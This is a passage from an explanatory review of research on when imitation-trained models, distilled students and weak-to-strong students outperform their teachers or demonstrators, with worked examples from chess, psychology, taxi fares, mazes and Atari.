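where j runs from 51 to 101 and C(101, j) is the number of ways to pick j people out of 101. A vote among three such people is right 65% of the time, and a vote among 11 is right 75% of the time. After 101 voters, only two percentage points are left to gain.

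The result changes if people share mistakes. Suppose that on a quarter of the questions most people believe the same myth, so each person has only a 15% chance of being right. On the other questions, each has a 75% chance. Everyone still scores 60% overall, but the majority vote gets almost all the ordinary questions right and almost all the myth questions wrong. It scores 75%, and adding more voters would not improve that.

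With enough voters, the score approaches the share of questions whose most popular answer is right. An evaluator can estimate this limit by polling the demonstrators before anyone trains a model.

When a question has many possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if far fewer than half of the demonstrators give it. This is why Abreu and colleagues' model could score over 80% when its 100 simulated experts each knew only 20% of the facts. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the true answer, while the other 80 picked false ones at random and so rarely agreed. At temperature 1, the model's accuracy stayed close to 20%.

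### Why a low temperature acts as a vote

A perfect imitator sampled at temperature 1 can't outperform its best demonstrator. When sampled near temperature zero, it always gives its demonstrators' most common answer, as a vote would.

Suppose two chess players face a position with one good move. Each plays it only 45% of the time. The first otherwise moves a knight to the wrong square, and the second otherwise pushes the wrong pawn. Because their mistakes differ, the good move is the most common one in their combined games, at 45% compared with 27.5% for each mistake. An imitator trained on those games finds the good move 45% of the time at temperature 1, 57% at temperature 0.5, and almost always at temperatures near zero.

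Zhang and colleagues prove three results about what imitation can gain from combining many demonstrators. The first is that an imitator beats its best demonstrator at all sufficiently low temperatures if and only if always choosing the most common answer would beat that demonstrator.

The second case is a single demonstrator who plays the best move with probability 1 − ρ and otherwise picks any legal move at random. If ρ is 90% and there are 30 legal moves, the best move still appears 13% of the time and each of the others 3%. With unlimited data and a temperature near zero, the imitator would play perfectly.

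In the third result, each demonstrator plays perfectly in one kind of position and at random in all others. Ten such specialists, each perfect in a different tenth of positions, would also play the best move 13% of the time on average in a position with 30 legal moves. The imitator would again play perfectly, even though nine of its ten teachers move at random in any given position.

These results show that demonstrators need little skill if their errors are random. But human errors are usually less random. A beginner who doesn't know about a common trap will fall into it repeatedly, and so will other beginners.

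Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers on a reading comprehension test. They did not compare the models with the people who wrote the models' training text, so the experiment shows only that reducing randomness helps outside chess too.

### Averaging one expert with themselves

Psychologists studied a similar effect decades before language models existed. In "judgmental bootstrapping", a researcher fits a simple formula to one expert's judgments and then uses the formula in place of the expert. Because the formula is fitted only to those judgments, this is a harder test than the one passed by the linear formulas Cunningham cites, which could be fitted to real outcomes.

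The formula can still win because it applies the expert's rule in the same way every time, while the expert gets tired or distracted. Suppose each judgment is the result of a fixed rule plus random noise that has nothing to do with the truth. Then

accuracy of the rule = accuracy of the expert / consistency of the expert,

where accuracy is the correlation with the truth and consistency is the correlation between the expert's judgments and the rule. An expert with an accuracy of 0.4 and a consistency of 0.8 has a rule with an accuracy of 0.5.

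Measured gains are mostly modest. In a 1970 paper, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg compared 29 clinicians with formulas fitted to their judgments. The clinicians had used personality tests to judge whether 861 patients were psychotic or neurotic. Their judgments had an average correlation of 0.28 with the actual diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas. Robyn Dawes studied a university's graduate admissions and found that the admissions committee's judgments had a correlation of 0.19 with later faculty ratings, compared with 0.25 for a formula that imitated the committee. Colin Camerer concluded in 1981 that this kind of imitation, called bootstrapping, improves judgment slightly under almost any realistic conditions.

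The gain also comes only once, because the formula is already perfectly consistent and a second formula fitted to its judgments would just reproduce it. If the expert gives too much weight to a misleading symptom, every copy will too.

### What chess imitators gain

Chess players disagree with each other more than one expert disagrees with themselves, and chess imitators show larger gains. Maia is a set of chess programs that predict human moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) describes nine versions, each trained on 12 million games between players in a different rating range, with the ranges running from 1100 to 1900. According to *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022), the version trained on 1100-rated players was rated 1487 in blitz, a fast form of chess. Lichess lists the same program at 1510 in a slower game. The blitz rating is 387 points above 1100, which corresponds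 to an expected score of about 90% against an 1100-rated player.

Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, who developed Maia, explain this in the same way as Zhang and colleagues. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, they compare playing the weakest Maia to playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Mistakes that many players share remain. In one position from a real game, the Maias predict that people stop playing a tempting but wrong pawn move only at a rating of around 1500, so a committee of weaker players would vote for it.

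Some of an imitator's advantage over its demonstrators can come from missing information about them. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) finds that a model with no information about the clock plays too strongly in positions where people are short of time. It can't distinguish rushed moves from considered ones, so it averages them. Given the clock, the model plays more like a human in those positions. Better imitation can therefore reduce an imitator's advantage, whereas one would expect the opposite if the advantage came from a deeper understanding of the game.

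Zhang and colleagues trained three chess models, called ChessFormers, that test averaging under more controlled conditions. Each had 50 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The models learned from Lichess games played between January and October 2023 by predicting the written record of each game one character at a time, without being given the rules or the players' ratings. A model that failed to produce a legal move in five attempts lost the game.

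Each model then played 100 games against the chess engine Stockfish at each of three difficulty levels, with Lichess ratings of about 1550, 1840 and 2140.

| Highest player rating in the training data | Model's rating at temperature 0.001 | Lead over the best players in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1500 | about 500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 | about 200 |
| 1500 | no higher than 1500 | none |

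The third model may still be better than most of its teachers, since 1500 was the highest rating in its data, not the average.

To find out where the improvement came from, Zhang and colleagues analysed 100 games by the first model. For each move it made at temperature 0.001, they sampled 100 alternatives at temperature 1 and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised that chance by an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, and by more than 5 points in some positions. The model also chose Stockfish's preferred move 30% of the time at the low temperature, compared with 23% at temperature 1. Much of the gain thus came from a small number of positions, as one would expect if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders.

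### Why the third model did not pass its teachers

Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the less varied moves in the higher-rated games, which leave fewer scattered errors for a vote to remove. But they could measure variety in only about 3,000 common positions per data set, mostly from the opening and the endgame, and many games are decided in the middlegame.

Newer chess models help test the rival explanation that small models which don't see the board can't get much beyond a rating of 1500. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) tested many public models against Stockfish at a fixed strength, with 1,000 games for each model discussed below. All of them played their most likely legal move without searching ahead.

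The comparison includes the third ChessFormer and Chess-GPT, a model of the same size that reads games in the same format. It also covers Badanin's model, CHSM8, before and after extra training on stronger players' games, as well as Maia-3, a recent successor to Maia, and a small Google DeepMind model that learned from a chess engine's evaluations. The ratings are on the engine's scale, so they are not comparable with Lichess ratings.

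| Model | Parameters | Learned from | Input | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChessFormer 1500 | 51 million | players rated up to 1500 | moves | 1733 |
| CHSM8 | 210 million | players rated 1800 or more | moves | 1837 |
| Chess-GPT | 51 million | records of games | moves | 1873 |
| CHSM8 after extra training | 166 million | as above, then players rated 2200 or more | moves | 1890 |
| Maia-3 | 79 million | players of all levels | board | 2271 |
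| DeepMind's model | 9 million | engine evaluations | board | 2403 |

Chess-GPT is 140 points stronger than ChessFormer 1500, enough for an expected score of 69% against it, so ChessFormer 1500 had not reached the limit for its size and format. The difference could come from the training data or from the amount of training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human games. At every size, the models kept getting better at solving chess puzzles with more training on those games. The ChessFormers trained for only 6 to 12 hours each, so they may have stopped too early.

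A larger model would probably not have learned a very different vote. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), which studies Maia-3 rather than Zhang and colleagues' models, reports that increasing Maia-3 from 5 million to 79 million parameters raised the share of human moves it predicted only from 55.4% to 57.1%. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that doubling the size of a 355-million-parameter model had little effect on prediction, and that the main constraint was the number of available human games.

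The format may matter more than the size. All the models in the table that are given only moves are rated below 1900, and both models that are given the board are rated above 2200, although these also had other training advantages. Better teachers made surprisingly little difference to CHSM8. The extra training on 26 million games by stronger players added 53 points. Badanin then trained 14 more versions, each on the games of one top player such as Magnus Carlsen or Garry Kasparov, and their ratings ranged from 1850 to 1910.

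The original Maias also suggest that the model was part of the problem. Anderson and colleagues write that every Maia plays above the level of its training games, including the versions trained on players rated 1500 and higher. If so, games at that level still contain errors that averaging can remove, and a program that is given the board position can benefit from that averaging. But they give no ratings for the stronger versions.

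The evidence therefore counts against a fixed ceiling of 1500 for small models, but it doesn't confirm that a lack of variety stopped the third ChessFormer from surpassing its teachers. Researchers could train the same small model on players rated up to 2000 to see whether it gets stronger. They could also train a model that takes the board position as input on games between players rated up to 1500. If that model also failed to surpass its teachers, the data would be the likely cause.

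### Drawing on the right specialist

A vote among people fails when most of them share a misconception. An imitator can still get the answer right if the few who know better write more about the subject, because it weights each answer equally, not each person. Suppose nine people believe the same myth about an insect and one entomologist doesn't. The nine would win a vote, but if the entomologist wrote 60 of the 100 answers in the training data, an imitator near temperature zero would give the correct one.

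Abreu and colleagues' formula for two experts expresses the same condition. They tested it by dividing their invented facts into 5,000 groups, which served as fields of expertise. If an expert was right about a share s of the facts in a field, the chance of writing down any given fact from that field was

αs + (1 − α).

Experts write about each field in proportion to how well they know it when α = 1, and equally about everything when α = 0. Even a small drop below 1 can greatly increase the share of false statements. For example, an expert who perfectly knows one field containing 1% of all facts, and knows nothing else, writes only true statements at α = 1 but about 20 false statements for every true one at α = 0.8.

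Abreu and colleagues tried values of α from 0.8 to 1 and experts who knew either 1% or 10% of the facts. In both cases the model could reach nearly perfect accuracy with enough experts, and it did better when the experts kept more closely to what they knew. The simulation corrupted each expert's unknown facts separately, so averaging probably contributed to the result.

An imitator can therefore know up to 100 times as much as any of its teachers without discovering anything. The size of its lead over them on a test of broad knowledge gives a forecaster very little evidence about whether that lead will keep growing.

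The same mechanism can make an imitator worse than the average person. Cunningham points out that the people who write most about a topic are sometimes the least accurate, as with conspiracy theories. Even well-meaning experts make the imitator worse if they write about everything. In Cunningham's mathematical model, two people who record only what they have seen produce an imitator better than either of them. If they also record their guesses about everything else, the imitator learns a mixture of their beliefs and does worse than either person in their own area.

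When the best specialist's answer is the most common one on every question, more writing by the same people adds nothing. The student can then improve only if new specialists contribute, or if it can answer questions that none of the specialists could.

### Combining what no one person knew

Cunningham gives a small algebraic example of an imitator answering a question that none of its sources can, and it works equally well with prices. Two people know that a coffee, a sandwich and a cake cost £12 together. One also knows that the sandwich and cake cost £9, so the coffee must be £3. The other knows that the coffee and sandwich cost £8, so the cake must be £4. Neither can work out the price of the sandwich, but anyone with both records can see that it is £5.

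This works only if the data have a structure that the student can learn and apply elsewhere. In the example, the total must equal the sum of the item prices. If the café gives a discount on three items, the inference is wrong, and the student could not detect the error from the two records.

Abreu and colleagues tested this kind of combination with two-step questions, such as which award a film's writer won. One expert might know who wrote the film, and another might know which award that writer won. The model trained on the single facts and on 80,000 two-step examples in which one expert knew both parts. The test used two-step questions that no expert could answer.

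They also worked out when a model should learn to combine facts. It could memorise the answer to each two-step example, or it could store the single facts and look up two of them in turn. If it prefers whichever solution needs less storage, it will learn to combine when

number of two-step examples ≥ number of single facts + a fixed cost of combining.

The invented world had about 54,500 facts. With 80,000 examples, the condition held unless the fixed overhead was equivalent to storing more than 25,500 facts.

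The results were much weaker than for the other two routes:

| Method | Accuracy on questions no expert could answer |
|---|---|
| Best shortcut without combining facts | 20% |
| Standard training | 34% |
| Standard training with more varied wording | 37% |
| Writing out the intermediate step | over 60% |

The model had learned almost all the single facts but had difficulty combining them. More two-step examples steadily improved its accuracy, but preliminary experiments suggested that a larger model would help little. The theory assumes a preference for simple solutions, which was apparently not strong enough in practice.

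Writing out the intermediate step helped because it split one hard question into two easy ones. Once the model has named the writer, it only has to recall which award that person won, and some expert in the training data knew that. A student's ability to combine its teachers' knowledge may therefore depend as much on how it answers as on what it learned. Evaluators who test only immediate answers could miss much of what a model can do.

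This route also takes longer to exhaust than the other two. The 54,500 facts in the experiment can be combined into roughly 150,000 two-step questions, and longer chains would produce many more. In mathematics, an enormous number of theorems follow from a few axioms. A student that combined facts reliably could keep answering new questions long after it stopped learning new facts.

A student that learns only by imitation couldn't supply a fact that no source had recorded and that didn't follow from the recorded ones. Abreu and colleagues note that their three routes leave out the discovery of new skills. Errors also accumulate in long chains of steps. If each consecutive pair of steps succeeded 60% of the time, a ten-step chain would succeed only about 8% of the time, and imitation alone gives the student no way to tell which chains went wrong.

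## When a student model outperforms the weaker model that taught it

A student model with only one teacher can't average over many teachers, but it can still outperform the one it has. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained large language models at OpenAI on labels from much smaller ones. In almost every setting, the large models became more accurate than their small teachers. The researchers wanted to know whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used the small models as stand-ins for people.

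### The original experiment

All the models had already been through pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. For each task, Burns and colleagues then took three steps:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and used it to label new examples. This model was the teacher.
2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels, mistakes included.
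3. They trained a separate copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do the task.

Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), compares the three results:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (student trained on true labels − teacher).

A PGR of 0% means the student did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 100% means it did as well as if every label had been correct.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of open models on 15 language tasks. On average, the teachers scored 79.2%, the students they taught 82.5%, and the students trained on true labels 86.3%. These averages give a PGR of 3.3/7.1, or 46%. The students were "strong" in the sense of size and pretraining, but before learning from their teachers they scored only 75.1%, below the teachers' own average.

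PGR doesn't show how large a student's lead over its teacher is. A student that leads by one percentage point has a PGR of 50% if training on correct labels would have put it two points ahead.

Burns and colleagues' results varied a lot between tasks:

| Task | PGR with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
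| Chess puzzles | near zero with the weakest teachers, up to 40% or more when teacher and student were close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

In chess, performance gap recovered (PGR) fell as the student got larger. It improved when each student labelled data for a slightly larger one. This method helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on chatbot answers.

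### Where the lead comes from

Much of the student's advantage comes from what it learned in pretraining. Suppose a small model labels film reviews as positive or negative but misses sarcasm. A large model that has read a lot of sarcastic writing mainly needs to learn that the task is to judge whether the reviewer liked the film, and the small model's labels are good enough to teach it that.

Burns and colleagues found some direct evidence for this. With five correctly answered examples in the prompt, their largest models did about as well on many tasks as they did after full training on correct answers. Five examples can't teach a model much about language, so they must already have had most of the ability.

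Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can outperform its weaker teacher in a simple neural network. Their task has an easy part specific to that task and a hard part common to many tasks. The teacher can't learn the hard part. A student that learned it in pretraining can pick up the easy part from the teacher's labels without losing the hard part.

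The student must also avoid copying the teacher's mistakes. With unlimited training on the labels, it would reproduce them perfectly and its PGR would be zero. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, which used limited data, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller students, probably because a small model's mistakes follow no pattern that a large model can easily learn. If the teacher made a simple mistake, such as marking every review that contains "not" as negative, the student would probably learn it quickly.

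Longer training can make a student worse. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but finding that point required correct answers, which a developer with only a weak teacher wouldn't have. Burns and colleagues got a larger improvement by adding a term to the training objective that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradict the teacher. For the weakest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%.

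A student can also average out noise in one teacher's labels, in effect by taking a majority vote across similar examples rather than across teachers. If the teacher is right only 51% of the time on yes-or-no questions and its errors are random, a vote over 10,000 similar examples is right about 98% of the time. Wu and Sahai find conditions under which, in an idealised version of this, the student becomes almost perfectly accurate even though the teacher's labels are close to random guesses.

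A student can outperform its teacher without any prior knowledge of the task, but it has to treat the right examples as similar. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows how ordinary training can help with this in linear models. Training picks up the strongest patterns in the data first, so a student can learn these before it fits the random errors left over from the teacher's training.

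Smoothing helps a student outperform its teacher only if the teacher was smoothed too little. Moniri and Hassani analyse this in ridge regression, a standard training method with a penalty that pulls a model towards simpler answers. A student with a suitable penalty can outperform a teacher whose penalty was too small, but not one whose penalty was already ideal or too large, because the student can only simplify the teacher's answers further.

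Goel and colleagues tried to separate what the student already knew from what it learned from its teacher. They looked at questions that the teacher got wrong but a copy of the student trained on true labels got right. The student answered 71.9% of these correctly, which they attribute to its prior ability. On questions where only the teacher was right, the student scored 42.2%, which they attribute to knowledge it gained from the teacher. The second figure is harder to interpret because Burns and colleagues had given these tasks only two possible answers, so some of the successes may be luck.

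### What disagreement with the teacher shows

If a student gets ahead by rejecting its teacher's mistakes, the amount it disagrees with its teacher should be related to the size of its lead. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement,

where all three are average squared differences. The error terms compare a model with the truth, and the disagreement compares the trained student with its teacher.

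As an example, suppose a student learns taxi fares from a teacher's estimates and can only learn rules that form a straight line.

| Miles | True fare (£) | Teacher's estimate | Student's closest straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 11 |
| 2 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| 3 | 30 | 32 | 31 |

The teacher's error is (4 + 1 + 4)/3 = 3, and its disagreement with the student is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2. The student's error is 1, exactly the teacher's error minus the disagreement. The student does better because it can't reproduce the mistaken dip in the teacher's second estimate.

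The proof treats each full set of answers as a point in space and uses Pythagoras's theorem. The student ends up at the reachable point closest to the teacher. If the truth is also reachable, the lines from the student to the teacher and to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees. The squared distance from teacher to truth is then at least the squared distance from student to teacher plus the squared distance from student to truth.

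A worse teacher can therefore produce a better student. In the taxi example, a second teacher with an error of only 2 and a disagreement of 0.5 would leave the student with an error of 1.5. The first teacher makes larger mistakes, but more of them are ones the student can't copy.

The theorem assumes that the student finds the best possible fit to the teacher's labels, that it can learn the true rule, and that any blend of two learnable rules is also learnable. The last condition holds when developers train only a network's final layer. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version, with small error terms, for a student that has limited data or can only approximate the true rule.

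If the student can't learn the truth, disagreeing with the teacher can increase its error. Suppose the fares really are £12, £19 and £32, so the teacher's error is 0. The student still learns the same straight line and disagrees with the teacher by the same amount, but its error is now 2. An evaluator who saw only the two models' answers couldn't tell this case from the first.

Later work extends the theorem to other settings. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, prove a similar result for the losses that developers use in classification. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, no longer assume that the student can learn the truth or blend rules, but they have to add a remainder:

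student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement + remainder.

For squared errors, the remainder is

2 × √(student's error) × √(student's squared distance from the average teacher),

where the average is over all the teachers that could have produced this student. When the taxi student has a perfect teacher, and no other teacher is possible, the remainder is 2 × √2 × √2 = 4. The bound is then 0 − 2 + 4 = 2, which is the student's actual error. Disagreement guarantees a gain only when it exceeds the remainder, and the remainder depends on the student's true error. An evaluator without correct answers can't calculate it.

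Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that for a standard classification loss, the student's error differs from the teacher's by at most C × √disagreement, where C is a constant. A student that barely disagrees with its teacher therefore can't be much better or much worse. Ordinary training reduces this disagreement, so the longer it continues, the smaller the student's possible advantage over its teacher.

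Goel and colleagues found that students improved more when their mistakes before training were less similar to their teacher's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement). Much of this probably reflects how accurate the teacher was compared with the student, since the correlation fell to −0.35 when they controlled for that difference.

### Proved limits on the gain

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, ask how far a student can get ahead without any prior knowledge. Their networks have two layers. The first is random and never changes, and training adjusts only the second. The teacher is as good as its size allows, and the student is much larger but starts from zero. On a scale where a model that always answers zero has an error of 1, they prove that

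student's error ≥ ¾ × (teacher's error)².

If the teacher's error is 0.1, the student's can't be less than 0.0075, or ¾ × 0.1². If each student then teaches another, the factor of ¾ falls to ¼, so no later student's error can be below 0.0025, however long the chain is.

In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) study random feature networks with an infinitely large student. Using an approximation for data with many dimensions, they find that the student's error can't fall below the square of the teacher's but can come within a constant factor of that limit. To get that close, the student has to stop training at the right time. Its error starts at 1 and, if training never stops, ends up equal to the teacher's. In between, the student has learned the main pattern but few of the teacher's mistakes.

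The best stopping time depends on how complex the pattern is. If the task combines simple and complex patterns, a time that suits one may not suit another, and the gain can be smaller. If the teacher is too small to learn the pattern, the student gains little or nothing.

*Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* shows that training on a weak teacher's labels can improve the scaling law for the test error, meaning the rate at which the error falls as training resources grow. A squared limit allows this. If successively better teachers have errors of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.025, the squares are 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.000625, so the student's error can fall much faster than the teacher's. But this improvement requires better and better teachers, and training longer on one teacher's labels doesn't produce it.

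Medvedev and colleagues' limit doesn't apply to students that start from a pretrained model, as Burns and colleagues' students did. A pretrained student might already be able to do the task perfectly, in which case even a poor teacher could bring its error to zero. How far a language model can outperform its teacher therefore depends mostly on its pretraining.

### When a model teaches a copy of itself

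In self-distillation, developers train a model, use its predictions as labels for a new copy, and sometimes repeat this several times. The copies receive no new information about the task, yet they are often more accurate than the original. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) proves for one family of models that each round reduces the number of patterns the student can use. The first few rounds can remove noise, but later rounds remove real patterns too.

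To see why in a simplified case, suppose a model has learned a real pattern at its correct strength of 10 and a false pattern at a strength of 4, which should be 0. Each round keeps 95% of the real pattern's strength and 50% of the false one's.

| Round | Real pattern | False pattern | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 9.5 | 2 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 8.6 | 0.5 | 2.3 |
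| 5 | 7.7 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 16.1 |

The second copy is the best, and the tenth is slightly worse than the original. An evaluator who stopped after two rounds would see that the error had fallen by almost 90% and might expect the next round to help.

*The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025) analyses a model that learns to separate two overlapping groups when some of the labels are wrong. With enough data and the best settings, the third round of self-distillation brings the error almost down to that of a model trained on correct labels. It helps little on small datasets, because the first model is too inaccurate to correct the labels. Even with enough data, the gain is limited to undoing the damage from wrong labels.

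### Larger students trained from scratch

Distillation experiments with language models show a similar rise and fall. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students from scratch to match their teachers' probabilities for the next token. The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, and some students were larger than their teachers. Because the students had no pretraining, any lead over their teachers had to come from the way they learned.

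Some of the larger students predicted real text better than their teachers. But when Busbridge and colleagues varied the amount of training from 8 billion to 512 billion tokens, the lead appeared only while the data was limited. With enough data, the student's loss rose again until it matched the teacher's. They explain that a larger student can represent everything its teacher computes, so with enough examples it becomes a copy. They don't explain why it gets ahead in the first place.

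The law they fitted to their results has the form

student's loss = teacher's loss + a term for imperfect copying.

The second term is always positive, so the formula never predicts that a student will beat its teacher. It is accurate to within about 1% across the paper's experiments, but a forecaster can't use it to estimate how large a student's lead will be or how long it will last.

Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary training on real text. Distillation was often more efficient when data was limited, but ordinary training always did better with enough data. A student that has fallen back to its teacher's level may therefore still improve a lot if it learns from something else. The limit comes from the teacher's outputs, but a forecaster who saw only the distillation results could mistake it for a limit of the student.

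Improving the teacher helped the student only up to a point. Further improvement made the student worse because the teacher's predictions became harder to match. The quality of the training data alone therefore doesn't determine how good the student will be.

### Whose ability the lead measures

When a pretrained student beats a weaker teacher, most of its lead probably comes from abilities it had before the teacher labelled anything. It is natural to compare the student with a copy trained on correct answers. If the two perform equally well, making better use of the teacher's labels would help little, and further progress requires a better base model or another source of information about the task.

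Goel and colleagues point out that this comparison can set the ceiling slightly too low, because the teacher may have knowledge the student lacks. In their experiments, the copy trained on correct answers scored 86.3%. A student that answered correctly whenever either that copy or the teacher did would have scored 89.2%.

Burns and colleagues note that their student models were pretrained on text written by people, many of whom could do these tasks well. The students outperformed small models, which is much easier than outperforming the people who wrote that text. If a future model has abilities beyond any human's, its pretraining may contain few direct examples of them, which could make them harder to bring out with human labels.

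Gains from having one model teach another may also shrink over time. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, even when they come from different developers. A student is less likely to correct its teacher's mistakes if it tends to make the same ones.

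## Getting better-than-demonstrated behaviour from demonstrations of mixed quality

In robotics and video games, experimenters can control the quality of demonstrations by recording an agent before it has finished training, adding random actions to its play, or giving a human operator an awkward controller. Students that only imitate these demonstrations usually perform at or below their teacher's level, while students also trained on information about which attempts went better sometimes far exceed it.

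### Why small errors add up

An imitator's loss can grow with the square of the task's length, because one mistake can take it into situations the demonstrations don't show. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, derived this bound. With an error rate of ε per step, the chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most about ε, and the student may then do badly on all the steps that remain. Over T steps, the expected loss can reach about

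ε × (T + (T − 1) + … + 1) ≈ εT²/2.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a case where losses really do grow this way. A student predicts a sequence of yes-or-no outputs, each of which depends on the one before. One mistake makes every later output wrong until a second mistake reverses it, and the expected number of wrong outputs is

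T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2.

At an error rate of 1%, that is about 0.5 wrong outputs in 10 steps but 29 in 100.

DAgger has the expert correct the student on its own attempts. The loss is then at most about uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. An expert can steer a drifting car back, so u is small in that case, but if the car goes over a cliff, u can be as large as T and the guarantee is no better than without DAgger.

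*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proves that even without corrections, the loss in performance grows only in proportion to the task's length, rather than with its square, under three conditions: the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the student can represent that behaviour exactly, and training uses the standard loss for language models. In the paper's tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators' length-adjusted scores fell no further behind the expert's on longer tasks.

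Physical robots can be much worse off because a steering angle, unlike a chess move, can be slightly wrong. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that a simple imitator's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that naturally dampens disturbances. The result covers every method that learns only from the expert's data. Imitation avoids the problem if the expert's attempts are sufficiently spread out. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) supports this remedy and a second one, having the robot commit to several actions at a time.

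An expert who sometimes makes mistakes and recovers may therefore be a better teacher than one who never makes them. But even eliminating compounding errors entirely would only bring an imitator up to its teacher's level, and surpassing the teacher requires extra information.

### Joining the good parts of different attempts

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from recorded attempts and their scores, without making any attempts of its own. Suppose two people walk through a maze and both pass the same fountain on the way to the exit.

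| Route | Entrance to fountain | Fountain to exit | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Person B | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| Joined route | 3 | 4 | 7 |

An imitator that copies each person half the time, at the entrance and again at the fountain, takes 14.5 steps on average. Copying only the better demonstration takes 14. Offline RL works backwards from the exit using the rule

steps left from a place = 1 + the fewest steps left from any place that a recorded move leads to.

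The shorter way from the fountain to the exit is B's, which takes 4 steps. The whole trip from the entrance therefore takes 3 + 4 = 7 steps using A's way to the fountain, or 10 + 4 = 14 using B's. The student follows A to the fountain and B from there, finishing in half the time either person took, even though neither is good at the maze.

This works only because the two routes cross. If they didn't, the student could do no better than B's 14 steps. More records can help a lot, since ten people who all pass the same five landmarks provide a million possible combined routes. But if there is a five-step route that nobody took, the student has no record of it and no chance to try it. A fixed set of records therefore limits how much the student can improve, although that limit may be far above the best demonstrator.

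In larger tasks, the student also has to estimate the value of moves that appear rarely or never in the records, and without new attempts it can't find out that an estimate was too high. This may be one reason the methods that learned from rewards needed wide coverage in the 6,750-run comparison in *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*.

### Inferring the goal from better and worse attempts

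Sometimes nobody has recorded scores, but someone can say which attempts were better. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, use such rankings in a method called T-REX:

1. Someone ranks the demonstrations from worst to best.
2. A neural network learns to assign a reward to each moment, so that better attempts get higher totals. If two attempts have totals R₁ and R₂, the model puts the probability that the second is better at e^R₂ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂).
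3. A student trains by RL on the learned reward.

They tested T-REX on eight Atari games. For each game, they ranked 12 demonstrations from an agent at different stages of its training, and hid the on-screen score from the reward model. These are five of the results:

| Game | Best demonstration | Imitation | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 32 | 13 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 8 | 587 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 568 | 3,336 |
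| Pong | −6 | −21 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 2,167 | 0 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. On a simulated hopping robot, it tolerated errors in up to about 15% of the paired comparisons used for ranking. On most of the robot tasks, it also did about as well with rankings based only on the assumption that an agent's later attempts were better than its earlier ones.

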